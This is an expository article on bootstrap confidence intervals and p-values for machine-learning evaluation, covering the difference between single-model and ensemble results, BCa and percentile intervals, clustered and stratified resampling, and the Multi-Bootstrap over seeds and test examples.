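# Bootstrap confidence intervals and p-values for single-model and ensemble results in machine-learning evaluation

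## Why an ensemble result has no standard deviation

Machine-learning researchers evaluate a trained model on a test set, a collection of labelled examples not used in training. They summarise the model's predictions on these examples in a single score, the metric. Common metrics are accuracy, the share of examples the model labels correctly, and mean squared error, which applies when the model predicts a quantity instead of a label. The score is uncertain because a different draw of test examples or a second training run would give a somewhat different result. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of values. The bootstrap is a general way to obtain such an interval by recomputing the score many times on random redraws of the observed data. How to apply it depends on whether the score describes single models or an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged.

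Neural network training is partly random. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, lists three sources of randomness: the initial weights, the order of the training data, and random alterations of the training images. A number called the seed fixes these random draws, and "seed" here also means the trained model that results. The rest of the recipe (architecture, data, optimiser) is the training procedure. Results can differ enough between seeds that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book on training agents by reward, calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". Jordan trained one image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and changed only the seed. Mean accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best run beat the worst by 1.4 points, while the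 two best published methods were less than one point apart for most of the benchmark's history.

### Five accuracies or one

Suppose a researcher trains K = 5 models that differ only in their seeds and tests each on the same n = 10,000 images. The accuracies (invented for this example) are 90.1, 90.6, 89.8, 90.4 and 90.1%. Their mean, ā, is 90.2%. The sample variance measures their spread:

s² = Σ (aₖ − ā)² / (K − 1)

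Here aₖ is the accuracy of model k, and the sum runs over all K models. The squared deviations add up to 0.38, so s² = 0.38 / 4 = 0.095, and the standard deviation s is about 0.31 points.

The researcher now builds an ensemble with the same five models as its members. For each image, every member outputs a probability for each class. The researcher averages the five probabilities for each class and takes the class with the highest average as the ensemble's answer. Comparing the 10,000 answers with the labels gives a single accuracy, say 91.5%. Voting is a similar method. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) describes it as a common way to combine models of one architecture, and quotes published systems built from five and eight seeds.

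With only one score, s² is undefined rather than zero. The mean equals that score, so the numerator is 0, and the denominator, K − 1, is also 0. The formula uses K − 1 because deviations from a sample's own mean always add up to zero, so only K − 1 of them are free to vary, and with one score none are. Software that divides by K will still print a standard deviation of 0.0, and a table entry of "91.5 ± 0.0" would then suggest perfect reproducibility without any evidence for it.

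Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, which studies diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They trained five networks and measured image quality for each network alone, for all ten possible pairs, and for the five together. They reported a mean and a standard deviation for single networks and for pairs, but only one value for the full ensemble, since there is only one way to choose five networks out of five. The standard deviation for pairs tends to be too small, because each network belongs to four of the ten pairs, which makes the pair scores more alike than the scores of ten separately trained pairs would be.

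### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

The number after a "±" sign can be any of several quantities. *Error bars*, a set of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, discusses the different "standard deviations" a reader may meet, including the standard error of the mean.

The standard deviation measures how much individual runs vary. In the example, a sixth model would typically land about 0.3 points from the mean. Training more models makes the estimate of this spread more accurate but does not shrink the spread. The standard error is the standard deviation that the mean would have if the researcher repeated the study many times with fresh seeds. Its estimate is s/√K, here 0.31/√5, or about 0.14 points. Using four times as many seeds would halve it.

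A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range with a stated level of confidence. The formula in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* is

ā ± t × s/√K

where t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution has heavier tails than the normal curve, to allow for the fact that s is itself an estimate from few runs. For five seeds t is 2.78, against 1.96 for a very large number, and the interval runs from 89.82 to 90.58%. The calculation assumes that accuracies vary between seeds in a roughly normal way.

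If the researcher repeated the whole study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, a share called the coverage. This does not mean that the true value has a 95% probability of lying between 89.82 and 90.58, because the true value is fixed and this interval either contains it or doesn't. It also does not mean that 95% of future runs will land inside the interval. Two of the five accuracies in the example, 89.8 and 90.6, already lie just outside it.

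Developers of large AI models mostly plot standard errors when they plot error bars at all, according to the blog article *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. A reader who mistakes such a bar for a 95% interval will be far too confident. If scores are normally distributed, a bar of one standard error on each side covers the true mean about 68% of the time with many seeds, and about 63% with five.

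### Score then average, or average then score

The two results in the example come from the same five models and the same images. They differ in the order of two operations. For a single-model result the researcher scores each model and then averages the scores. For an ensemble result the researcher averages the predictions and then computes the score once. If M stands for the metric and fₖ for the predictions of model k, the two pipelines are

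single-model result = (1/K) Σ M(fₖ)

ensemble result = M( (1/m) Σ fₖ )

where m is the number of members. *SpiderNets* (2025), a study of vision models that predict how much fear an image provokes, reports results of both kinds and spells out this difference between them.

The order of averaging and scoring matters for accuracy because accuracy is not a linear function of the predictions. Suppose five models give an image of a cat probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 for "cat", with the remainder going to "dog". Three models are right, so the average single-model score on this image is 0.6. The mean probability is 0.58, so the ensemble is also right and scores 1. If the probabilities are instead 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, three models are still right, but the mean is 0.4 and the ensemble scores 0. Averaging the predictions can therefore raise or lower the score on any one image. Over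 a whole test set, the gains usually outweigh the losses for classifiers, but the definition of accuracy does not guarantee this.

### The expected error of an ensemble

Squared error permits an exact account of the gain. Take one test example with true value y. Let f be the prediction of a model with a random seed, μ the average of f over all possible seeds, and σ² its variance over seeds. The error splits into two parts, f − y = (μ − y) + (f − μ). After squaring and averaging over seeds, the cross term disappears, because f − μ averages to zero:

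E[(f − y)²] = (μ − y)² + σ²

Now replace f with the mean prediction of m members. This mean also averages to μ over seeds, so the term (μ − y)² stays as it was. The variance of a mean of m independent predictions is σ²/m. Averaging over all test examples, and writing b² for the average of (μ − y)² and v for the average of σ², gives

expected squared error of an ensemble of m members = b² + v/m

The term b² is the error that averaging cannot remove. It includes the mistakes that all seeds tend to share and any noise in the labels. The term v is the variance between seeds. If b² = 4 and v = 2, the expected error is 6 for a single model, 5 for an ensemble of two, 4.4 for five and 4.2 for ten. It approaches 4 as the ensemble grows.

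Textbooks often present a similar decomposition but average over something different. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) splits expected error into squared bias, variance and noise, averaging over possible training sets. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) averages over model initialisations instead and notes that this departs from standard usage. The formula above follows the second convention, with the training data fixed and only the seed changing.

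Independence between members is the assumption most likely to fail. *Neural Subnetwork Ensembles* (2023) points out that an ensemble's error also depends on the covariance between its members. If c is the average covariance between two different members, the expected error becomes

b² + v/m + (1 − 1/m)c

and a large ensemble approaches b² + c. For separately seeded runs on fixed data, c is zero. It is generally positive for cheaper ensembles whose members all come from one training run, such as snapshots of the model at several moments of training. It is also positive if the researcher counts the training set as random, because all members then inherit the peculiarities of the same sample.

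Part of the result holds without independence. Razafindralambo and colleagues use only the convexity of squared-error loss to prove that an ensemble of K models has a loss no higher than the average loss of the K ensembles formed by leaving out one member. In their experiments, averaging lowered the training loss slightly, as the theorem predicts, but did not consistently improve the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of image quality that compares features of generated and real pictures.

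An experiment by Jordan shows the same pattern in accuracy, although accuracy does not obey b² + v/m either. Jordan weakened the CIFAR-10 training procedure in two separate ways, by removing 80% of the training data and by turning off data augmentation. Single models averaged about 87.5% accuracy in both cases, but large ensembles reached 89.8% with the reduced data and 91.2% without augmentation. Accuracy also varied more between runs without augmentation, with 3.5 times the variance.

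A researcher therefore cannot use the single-model error bar for the ensemble. The interval from 89.82 to 90.58% is for the mean accuracy of single models, so it is no contradiction that the ensemble's 91.5% lies well outside it. Ensembles of five and ten models also estimate different quantities. Their expected errors are b² + v/5 and b² + v/10, so an ensemble result is hard to interpret unless the author states m, the number of models.

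### Three questions for an interval

The ensemble's accuracy is still uncertain, even though it has no standard deviation. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024) helps locate the uncertainty by distinguishing between evaluating a *system* and evaluating a *method*. People evaluate a system when they want to know how a trained model that will be used unchanged will perform, and a method when they want to know whether a way of building systems works and expect to train again. The paper credits the distinction to the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who used the terms "classifiers" and "algorithms".

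An ensemble of five trained models can be evaluated as a finished product or as one sample of what the procedure "train five seeds and average" produces. Since a procedure can produce either single models or ensembles, there are three things to evaluate: a particular finished model or ensemble, a procedure that produces single models, and a procedure that produces ensembles.

| Question | True value that the interval should contain | What changes when the study is repeated |
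|---|---|---|
| How good is this fixed predictor? | Score of this one model or ensemble on unlimited new examples | Test examples |
| How good is a typical run of the procedure? | Mean score of single models over all seeds | Seeds and test examples |
| How good is a typical ensemble of size m? | Mean score over all ensembles of m seeds | All m seeds and test examples |

For the fixed predictor, the single accuracy of 91.5% is enough to compute a standard error, because it is an average over 10,000 answers, each right or wrong. If the images are independent draws, the standard error is √(0.915 × 0.085 / 10,000), or about 0.28 points. This is twice the standard error of 0.14 points from the five single-model accuracies. The 0.28 reflects variation from sampling the images, while the 0.14 reflects variation between seeds with the images held fixed. The t interval above accounts only for the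 seeds, so it is incomplete as a statement about typical runs on new data.

A researcher who trains a typical ensemble of five models has only one ensemble result. The direct remedy is to train more ensembles. Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, repeated their whole pipeline on five splits of the data and trained a ten-member ensemble on each, which gave them five values of every metric from which to compute an ordinary t interval. This required training fifty models for each training method. Resampling the models already trained takes less compute but has its own weaknesses.

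The more stable training is, the closer the result for one fixed model is to the result for a typical run. Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test images into two halves and checked whether runs that did well on one half also did well on the other. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points. After subtracting the variance that independent errors on a finite test set would produce, Jordan estimated that true accuracy, on unlimited images of the same kind, varies between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.03 points, compared with 0.15 on the test set. Most of the observed spread between seeds therefore comes from the finite test set, and any one run is nearly as good as any other.

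This does not hold everywhere. Jordan also fine-tuned the language model BERT-large on a sentence-comparison task 1,000 times. Across runs, the standard deviation was 2.24 points for test-set accuracy and an estimated 2.08 points for true accuracy. Some runs really were much better than others, so an interval for one run would be a poor predictor of another run's accuracy.

### What NeurIPS asks authors to state

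Publication rules already require authors to say which kind of variation they mean. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems introduced a paper checklist (NeurIPS, 2021) and now rejects papers without it before review (NeurIPS, 2026).

Item 7 concerns statistical significance. In the 2026 paper template, NeurIPS tells authors to answer "yes" if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests at least for the experiments behind their main claims. They should then state:

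- which factors of variability the error bars capture, for example the train/test split, the initialisation or the overall run;
- how they calculated the bars, whether by a formula, a library function or the bootstrap;
- what they assumed, such as normally distributed errors;
- whether a bar shows the standard deviation or the standard error of the mean.

NeurIPS accepts one-sigma error bars if they are labeled as such. When authors have not verified normality, it prefers a two-sigma bar to a claimed 96% confidence interval. It also warns against symmetric bars on skewed results, because they can extend to impossible values such as negative error rates.

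The item does not mention ensembles, but it requires authors to state the factors of variability, which is enough to separate the three questions. For the ensemble in the example, "95% bootstrap interval over 10,000 test images, for one fixed ensemble of five seeds" would be a sufficient label. Authors may also answer "no" with a justification, and the template gives the amount of computation required as an example. That is a fair reason to omit an interval for a typical ensemble, since computing one could require training dozens of models, but a weak reason to omit one for the fixed ensemble, because redrawing test examples requires no further training.

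## Resampling the test set to get an interval for a fixed predictor

The most direct way to learn how much a fixed predictor's score varies is to score it on several test sets. In *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, Howard, Qi and Silva (2026) prefer this method wherever the data allow it, and give five to ten independent test sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples as typical for machine learning. Most researchers have only one test set, so the bootstrap approximates having several by drawing new test sets from its examples.

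### One test set in place of many

Let θ be the accuracy that the five-member ensemble from the earlier example would reach on unlimited new images, and let θ̂ = 91.5% be its accuracy on the 10,000 test images. To measure how far θ̂ tends to fall from θ, a researcher would have to draw many test sets from the population of images. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed drawing them from the observed sample instead, with each of the n examples having probability 1/n on every draw. If the sample resembles the population, the score should vary across these artificial test sets about as much as it would across real ones.

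The bootstrap applies the plug-in principle, which is to substitute an estimate for whatever is unknown (Hesterberg, 2014, *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*). Statisticians do this with a single number when they use the sample standard deviation in place of the unknown population value, and the bootstrap does it with a whole distribution. Averaging a score over the test set involves the same substitution, since the average is an expectation under the distribution that picks test examples uniformly, as Ferrer and Ramos (2024) point out in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*.

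For a fixed predictor the procedure is:

1. Run the predictor once on all n test examples, and store one row per example with the label and the prediction.
2. Compute the metric on all n rows. This is the estimate θ̂.
3. Draw n rows at random with replacement, so that every draw can pick any row, including one that an earlier draw picked.
4. Compute the metric on the drawn rows and record the result, θ̂*.
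5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are B values of θ̂*, for example 10,000.
6. Take the standard deviation of the B values as the standard error, and use their quantiles for an interval.

These steps work however the predictor makes its predictions, so they apply unchanged to a frozen ensemble. The stored prediction for each image is then the average over the members. That average does not depend on which other images are in the resample, so drawing stored averages gives the same result as running all five members again on every artificial test set, and takes almost no computation.

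Some textbooks use "bootstrap" for a different procedure. In *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, Raschka (2018) resamples the whole data set and fits a new model to each resample, which measures how well a learning algorithm does on data of that size. A fixed predictor is not refitted, and the resampled rows must come from held-out data. Howard and colleagues add that nobody should have used these rows to choose the architecture or settings.

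### An example with ten test items

Suppose an ensemble classifies ten test items, labelling an item "positive" when its mean probability exceeds 0.5. The last three columns of the table show how many times each item appeared in each of three resamples (all numbers are invented).

| Item | Label | Mean probability | Outcome | Resample 1 | Resample 2 | Resample 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | 0.92 | right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
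| 2 | positive | 0.81 | right | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | positive | 0.67 | right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | positive | 0.38 | wrong | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | negative | 0.74 | wrong | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | negative | 0.41 | right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | negative | 0.33 | right | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | negative | 0.22 | right | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | negative | 0.15 | right | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | negative | 0.06 | right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ensemble gets items 4 and 5 wrong and the other eight right, so θ̂ = 0.8. Resample 1 contains item 4 once and item 5 twice, so the ensemble makes three mistakes and its accuracy is 0.7. Resample 2 contains neither item, so the accuracy is 1.0. Resample 3 contains each of them twice, so the accuracy is 0.6.

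For accuracy, the interval can be calculated without a computer. Each draw picks a correctly answered item with probability 0.8, so the number of correct answers in a resample follows a binomial distribution with ten trials. About 0.6% of resamples have four or fewer correct answers and 3.3% have five or fewer, so the 2.5th percentile is 0.5. The 97.5th percentile is 1.0, because 10.7% of resamples contain no mistakes. The interval from 0.5 to 1.0 is very wide, as expected with only ten items.

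Drawing with replacement makes each draw an independent pick from the same distribution, just as each real test example is an independent pick from the population. Without replacement, every resample of ten items would be the original test set in a different order, so every score would be 0.8 and the standard error would be zero. Ten items give 92,378 possible resamples, ignoring order. A resample omits any particular item with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 0.349 for n = 10 and, as Raschka notes, approaches 0.368 for large n.

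Efron used the same right-or-wrong case as the simplest illustration of the bootstrap and showed that the variance of the resampled mean is exactly θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n. For the ensemble with 91.5% accuracy on 10,000 images, this gives the standard error of 0.28 points from the previous section. A researcher can therefore skip the bootstrap for plain accuracy on independent examples, because it only reproduces a textbook formula. It becomes useful when the metric or the sampling is more complicated.

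The resampled scores centre on θ̂, not θ. If the test set is unusually easy, the resampled test sets will be easy too, and drawing more of them won't reveal the problem. Their scores also vary slightly too little. For a mean, Hesterberg gives the factor as √((n − 1)/n), which is 0.95 for ten examples and almost exactly 1 for 10,000.

### Four intervals from the same resamples

The table gives four common 95% intervals, where q(p) is the p-quantile of the B resampled scores and se is their standard deviation. The last column shows each interval for a predictor with 95 correct answers out of 100, calculated from the binomial distribution instead of a finite number of resamples.

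| Interval | Formula | 95 of 100 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | θ̂ ± 1.96 × se | 0.907 to 0.993 |
| Percentile | q(0.025) to q(0.975) | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| Basic | 2θ̂ − q(0.975) to 2θ̂ − q(0.025) | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| BCa | q(α₁) to q(α₂) | 0.89 to 0.98 |

The normal interval takes only the standard error from the bootstrap. It works for metrics that have no standard-error formula, but it is always symmetric and can extend past 1.

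The limits of the percentile interval are percentiles of the resampled scores, so the interval can be asymmetric and always stays within the range of possible values. It also doesn't depend on the scale, so computing it for the error rate and converting the limits to accuracy gives the same interval as computing it for accuracy directly.

The basic interval, also called the reflected or reverse percentile interval, assumes that the observable difference θ̂* − θ̂ has the same distribution as the estimate's error, θ̂ − θ. If resampled scores fall as far as 0.05 below θ̂, then θ̂ may be 0.05 below θ, so θ may be 0.05 above θ̂. If the percentile interval extends further below θ̂ than above it, the basic interval extends further above, and vice versa.

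This reflection helps if the metric has a constant bias. Hesterberg gives the example of a statistic that is on average 0.2 standard errors too high. A correct 90% interval would run from 1.84 standard errors below the estimate to 1.44 above it, and the basic interval does. The percentile interval runs from 1.44 below to 1.84 above, because resampling adds the bias again to an estimate that already contains it.

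Skewed data reverse the ranking. Hesterberg's second case is the mean of a sample from a population with a long right tail, where a correct interval runs from 1.13 standard errors below the sample mean to 2.75 above it. The percentile interval runs from 1.43 below to 1.81 above, so its upper side is longer, as it should be, but not by enough. The basic interval is wrongly longer on the lower side, and Hesterberg recommends it for teaching but not for use in practice.

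High accuracies have the same problem. With 100 examples, the standard error is 0.030 if the true accuracy is 0.90 but only 0.014 if it is 0.98. A predictor with a true accuracy of 0.99 would get 95 or fewer answers right in 0.3% of test sets, yet the first three intervals in the table extend to 0.99 or beyond. The true value is more likely to be well below 0.95 than equally far above it.

### The two constants in BCa

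BCa stands for "bias-corrected and accelerated". The interval still consists of two quantiles of the resampled scores, but it replaces the levels 0.025 and 0.975 with

α₁ = Φ( z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ − 1.96)) )

α₂ = Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ + 1.96)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. The bias correction z₀ measures how far the estimate lies from the middle of the resampled scores:

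z₀ = Φ⁻¹( share of θ̂* values below θ̂ )

If half of the values lie below θ̂, z₀ is zero. The acceleration a measures how quickly the standard error changes as the true value changes. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) is one of several recent works that compute it with the jackknife, which means leaving out one example at a time. Let θ̂₍ᵢ₎ be the metric without example i, and dᵢ the average of all n such values minus θ̂₍ᵢ₎. Then

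a = Σ dᵢ³ / ( 6 (Σ dᵢ²)^(3/2) )

This measures skewness and is zero if the influences of single examples are symmetric. When a = z₀ = 0, the levels are 0.025 and 0.975, so BCa gives the percentile interval.

DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, derive the BCa formula by assuming that, on some transformed scale, the estimate is normally distributed with a bias of −z₀ standard errors and a standard error of 1 + aφ, where φ is the true value on that scale. Under these assumptions the BCa limits are exactly right, and the user doesn't need to know the transformation. The method thus corrects for a non-normal shape, bias, and a standard error that is not constant. For large n, its one-sided coverage error generally shrinks in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the standard normal interval.

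For the predictor with 95 of 100 correct answers, z₀ is −0.065 and a is −0.069. These values change the levels to 0.008 and 0.946, which moves the interval down to 0.89–0.98. The Wilson interval, which comes from a standard formula for proportions, is similar at 0.888–0.978.

The value of z₀ depends on how the software treats ties. In this example, 18% of resamples tie with the estimate at exactly 0.95, and the calculation above counts half of them as below it. If none are counted, z₀ drops to −0.295 and the levels drop to about 0.0015 and 0.885, a large change. MedCalc's *A technical note on the computation of BCa bootstrap confidence intervals* describes a correction to the usual formula, because z₀ should be zero when half the distribution's values are at or below the estimate. Ties are common for accuracy on small test sets and rare for continuous metrics.

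For the ensemble on 10,000 images, the choice of interval hardly matters because all four run from about 90.95% to 92.05% and agree to within 0.02 points. BCa is the better default with only a few hundred examples or with scores close to 1. None of the intervals helps if the predictor makes no mistakes on the test set, because every resample then scores 1.0 and the percentile interval has zero width.

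### F1, AUC and other metrics that are not averages

Accuracy is an average of one number per example. Many other metrics are not, so the formula for the standard error of a mean does not apply to them. The F1 score combines true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) over the whole test set:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is a ratio whose denominator varies from one test set to the next, and it can't be computed by averaging per-item scores. The bootstrap handles this by recomputing the ratio on each resample. In the ten-item example, F1 is 6/8 = 0.75 on the original data and 0.67, 1.0 and 0.5 on the three resamples.

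The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive item has the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The ten items form 4 × 6 = 24 pairs, and the ensemble ranks 21 of them correctly, for an AUC of 0.875. The pairs are not independent, because they share items. Item 4 alone is in six of them. Resampling items and then forming the pairs preserves this dependence. The three resamples have AUCs of 0.79, 1.0 and 0.75.

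BCa suits such metrics because it needs only their values on resamples and on leave-one-out sets. The bootstrap t, a competing method, divides each resampled error by a standard error computed on the same resample. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) notes that this becomes difficult for statistics other than means, because that standard error may not be easy to compute.

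The choice of interval matters when a metric is biased. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) measure language models' sensitivity to prompt wording by subtracting a model's lowest accuracy over four prompt versions from its highest. For Phi-4-mini on SST-2, a benchmark for classifying sentences as positive or negative, the gap is 0.084, with a 95% interval from 0.050 to 0.120. Even if the four versions were equally good, chance would make their accuracies on 500 examples differ, so such a gap tends to be too large, and resampling widens it further. The bias is probably negligible for Mistral-7B, whose gap is 0.500, but Phi-4-mini's smaller gap warrants more caution.

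The bootstrap fails for metrics that depend on one or two extreme examples, such as the largest error on the test set. The largest error in a resample can never exceed the observed maximum, and it equals that maximum in the roughly 63% of resamples that include the worst example. Hesterberg warns that the bootstrap fails altogether for a maximum and can do badly for medians of small samples.

If only 3 of 100 test examples are positive, 4.8% of resamples contain no positives, so their AUC is undefined. A stratified bootstrap avoids this by resampling within each class, here drawing 3 times from the 3 positives and 97 times from the 97 negatives. Whether to stratify should depend mainly on how the test set was collected, because Hesterberg's general rule is to resample the way the original data were sampled. If the creators of a benchmark deliberately collected 500 examples per class, a new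 version would have the same class sizes, and stratifying is correct. If the class sizes arose by chance, fixing them removes a real source of variation, although it is sometimes reasonable to treat them as given.

Resampling within small strata also makes the spread too narrow, because n in the factor √((n − 1)/n) is then the size of each stratum instead of the whole sample. Hesterberg encountered an extreme case in a British government survey of welfare fraud, where each stratum had two people and the bootstrap standard error was too small by a factor of √(1/2), about 0.71. A stratum of three positive examples gives a factor of 0.82 for any quantity that depends only on them, such as the share of positives that the model detects.

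### Poisson weights for large test sets

A resample can be described by how many times it includes each example, as in the last three columns of the table of ten items. Each count follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability 1/n, and the counts add up to n. For large n, this is almost a Poisson distribution with mean 1. The Poisson bootstrap draws each count independently from the Poisson distribution, so the total can differ from n.

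This saves a great deal of work when the data do not fit on one machine. A program can read each example once, draw B counts for it and update B running totals, without knowing n in advance. Hesterberg describes how Google used the method for statistics on search queries, where each user's records were spread over many machines. The program generates a user's counts from a random seed derived from the user's cookie, so every machine gets the same counts for that user without any communication.

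The total number of examples now varies between resamples, with a standard deviation of √n, or 100 for a test set of 10,000. Accuracy must therefore be a weighted average,

θ̂* = Σ cᵢxᵢ / Σ cᵢ

where cᵢ is the count for example i, and xᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Dividing by n instead of Σ cᵢ looks harmless but isn't. The variance would then be θ̂/n instead of θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n, and the standard error for the ensemble would be 0.96 points instead of 0.28.

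Gamst, Reyes and Walker (2017), in *Estimating the Operating Characteristics of Ensemble Methods*, apply Poisson weights to the test set of a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, but keep the original class sizes in the denominators. They expect the resulting error to be small for large test sets. However, the error in each resampled score shrinks at the same rate as the standard error as n grows, so the interval stays too wide by the same factor. It is much too wide for rates close to 1 and only slightly too wide for rates close to 0. Weighting the denominators as well corrects the width.

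### Patients instead of scans

The algorithm treats the rows as independent draws. They are not independent if the test set contains ten scans of each patient, because a model that misreads one scan is more likely to misread the others from that patient. Questions about the same text passage are also dependent, since a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong.

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose there are G patients with g scans each, so that n = Gg. Let σ² be the variance of the score on a single scan, and ρ the correlation between the scores on two scans of the same patient. The sum of one patient's scores has variance gσ² + g(g − 1)ρσ². Adding up G independent patients and dividing by n² gives

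variance of the mean = (σ²/n) × (1 + (g − 1)ρ)

Resampling scans estimates only the first factor, σ²/n. The resulting interval is too narrow by a factor of √(1 + (g − 1)ρ).

Suppose the 10,000 images in the example are scans of 1,000 patients, with ten scans each and ρ = 0.3. The second factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. Its square root is 1.92, so the standard error rises from 0.28 to 0.54 points and the interval widens from 90.95–92.05% to 90.45–92.55%. The test set contains about as much information as 2,700 independent scans. Even a weak correlation matters in large groups. With 20 questions per passage and ρ = 0.1, the interval should be 1.7 times as wide as the naive one.

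The remedy is to resample whole clusters. The researcher draws G patients with replacement, takes all the scans of each drawn patient (twice if the patient is drawn twice), and computes the metric on the combined rows. This requires no estimate of ρ and allows patients to have different numbers of scans. The BCa jackknife likewise leaves out one patient at a time, and the Poisson bootstrap gives all of a patient's scans the same count, as Google did with all of a user's queries.

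The resampling unit depends on what a second study would collect anew. If it would recruit new patients at the same hospitals, the unit is the patient. If the result should hold for hospitals in general, the unit is the hospital, and a test set from four hospitals is effectively a sample of four, however many scans it contains. The bootstrap is unreliable with so few clusters, and the narrowness factor alone multiplies the interval's width by √(3/4), or about 0.87.

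### What the interval leaves out

Resampling test rows without retraining gives an interval for how good this one predictor is, the first of the three questions in the previous section. Gamst and colleagues open with performance curves for two random forests of 256 trees each, built with the same algorithm and training data and tested on the same 10,000 images. The forests differ only in the random choices made during training, yet one curve is visibly higher, which could be mistaken for a difference in quality between two algorithms. A narrow test-set interval around either curve would not show how well another forest would perform. Likewise, the interval for the five-member ensemble does not account for the variation from drawing another five seeds.

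The interval also doesn't correct for choosing the predictor by its test score. If a researcher tries twenty ensembles and reports the one with the best test score, part of that score is probably luck on these particular examples, and the resampled scores centre on the inflated value. Scoring the chosen ensemble on a fresh test set would remove this bias, which persists however many resamples are drawn.

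The interval applies only to new examples of the same kind as those in the test set. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested language models on AG News, a benchmark for sorting news items by topic, with 500 examples for each prompt version. Llama-3.2-3B had an average accuracy of 0.747 over three prompt versions that kept the instruction next to the question. An accuracy of that size on 500 examples has a 95% interval of roughly ±0.04. Moving the instruction away from the question reduced the model's accuracy to 0.276.

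## Intervals for single-model results averaged over seeds

An interval for a typical run has to allow for two changes in a repeated study: K new models and n new test examples.

### Resampling only seeds or only examples

Many published intervals account for variation across seeds or across test examples, but not both. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026), a study of a small object detector, resamples only seeds. With four runs per setting, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible ordered resamples, so the study computes all of them instead of drawing at random. It notes that none of its intervals cover the uncertainty from testing on only 31 photographs.

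*Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026), a paper on medical image segmentation, averages each image's scores over three seeds and then resamples the images 10,000 times. This treats the three trained models as fixed. For some results, the paper also reports "seed-resampled" intervals, which resample the seeds as well as the images.

Leaving out one source of variation narrows an interval by an amount that depends on the data. In *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a study of models trained on participants' long-term records, scores have a standard deviation of 0.006 to 0.008 between seeds and 0.009 to 0.032 between participants. Leaving out the variation between seeds would narrow the study's intervals by roughly a fifth.

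Coverage can fall much further. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) simulates comparisons of two training methods with the same true AUC. When true AUC varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, 95% intervals from resampling only the test items contained the true difference about 53% of the time. Coverage was no better with twelve runs per method than with two, because extra runs also made the interval narrower.

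An interval from seeds alone is valid for the procedure's average performance on this particular test set. Knopov and Shvai think people usually want to know this when they compare methods on a benchmark. The interval does not cover performance on new examples of the same kind, but a reader will probably assume it does unless the author specifies that it applies only to this test set.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

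Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, proposed a bootstrap that redraws seeds and examples together. They had trained the language model BERT 25 times with different seeds, at about four and a half days per run on 16 of Google's TPU chips, and wanted to draw conclusions about the training procedure instead of one trained model. Their Multi-Bootstrap works as follows:

1. Run all K models on all n test examples and store the predictions in a table with one row per example and one column per seed.
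2. Compute the metric for each column and average the K values. This is the estimate θ̂.
3. Draw K seeds with replacement.
4. Draw n examples with replacement, once.
5. Score every drawn seed on that same set of drawn examples. A seed drawn twice counts twice.
6. Average the K scores and record the result, θ̂*.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until there are B values, and take their quantiles for an interval.

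The table below shows one resample for three models and five examples (invented numbers), where 1 is a correct answer.

| Example | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Times drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The three accuracies are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, so θ̂ = 0.533. Suppose step 3 picks seed 1 once and seed 3 twice. On the drawn examples, seed 1 has three correct answers out of five, and seed 3 has one. The recorded value is (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.333.

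This interval is for single models because step 5 scores each drawn seed separately and step 6 then averages the scores. Averaging the seeds' predictions before scoring them would give a value for an ensemble instead. The procedure needs no further training, and it also works for the clustered data of the previous section if step 4 draws patients instead of scans.

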